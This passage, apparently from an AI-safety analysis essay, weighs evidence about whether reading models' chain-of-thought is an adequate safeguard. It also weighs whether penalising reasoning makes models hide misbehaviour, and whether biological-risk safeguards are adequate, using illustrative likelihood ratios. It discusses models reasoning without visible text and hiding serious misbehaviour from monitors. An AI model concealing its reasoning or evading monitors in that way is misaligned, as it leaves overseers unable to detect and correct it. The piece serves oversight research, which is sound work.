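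This may already have begun. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model reasons less in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had signed the 2025 statement that asked developers to report such changes. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring, and asked all frontier developers to publish how much their models can do without writing out their reasoning.

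So the developers do not agree that reading a model's reasoning is an adequate safeguard, and OpenAI has published evidence that it will become less reliable. That warning deserves some weight because OpenAI uses this kind of monitoring to argue that its models are safe, and had little to gain from casting doubt on it. Suppose OpenAI would have given this warning with probability 0.2 if the safeguard were adequate for its next models, and 0.6 if it were not. The ratio of the two is one third, which is evidence against adequacy. But a careful company might also warn about the future when its present monitoring was fine, and then the ratio could be close to 1.

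A reasonable range for the broad claim is therefore one third to 1. The range would change most if we learned how often the monitors catch a current frontier model that is trying to hide serious misbehaviour. To measure this, testers would have to set up the misbehaviour themselves or detect it without relying on the monitors, since a developer can't use the monitors' own alarms to count what they missed.

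### Comparing the two practices

| Claim | Illustrative likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The biological threshold is well placed | 1.1 to 6 | 33% to 72% |
| The biological safeguards are adequate | 1.1 to 2.7 | 33% to 54% |
| Penalising the reasoning hides misbehaviour | 3 to 11 | 57% to 82% |
| Reading the reasoning is an adequate safeguard | One third to 1 | 13% to 30% |

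The evidence is strongest for the claim about penalties. Only two companies' experiments went into the calculation, but the results could have contradicted what the companies expected. Six developers endorsed the biological threshold, but none of them risked being proved wrong by doing so. The question about penalties is also much easier, and a small training run can help to answer it.

In both cases, a developer could easily treat the better-supported claim as proof of the other one. It might say that the whole industry agrees on biological thresholds and that it has installed the safeguards its threshold calls for. Or it might say that experiments at two companies support its policy of leaving the reasoning alone and that its monitors have found nothing alarming. All of these statements could be true even if the safeguard were inadequate.

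The result also depends on the starting probability. A reviewer who first thought it 50% likely that penalties hide misbehaviour would end up between 75% and 92%. For the biological safeguards, starting at 50% gives a result between 53% and 73%, which is still far too low for a safeguard against mass murder.

Some of the missing facts would be harder to obtain than others. A developer that keeps good records could probably list its training runs within days. Running the same test attacks against several developers' complete biological safeguards would take a skilled team much longer, and the team would need permission to attempt things the developers normally prohibit. A reviewer who can press for only one should choose the shared test attacks, because an undetected failure in those safeguards could kill a great many people.
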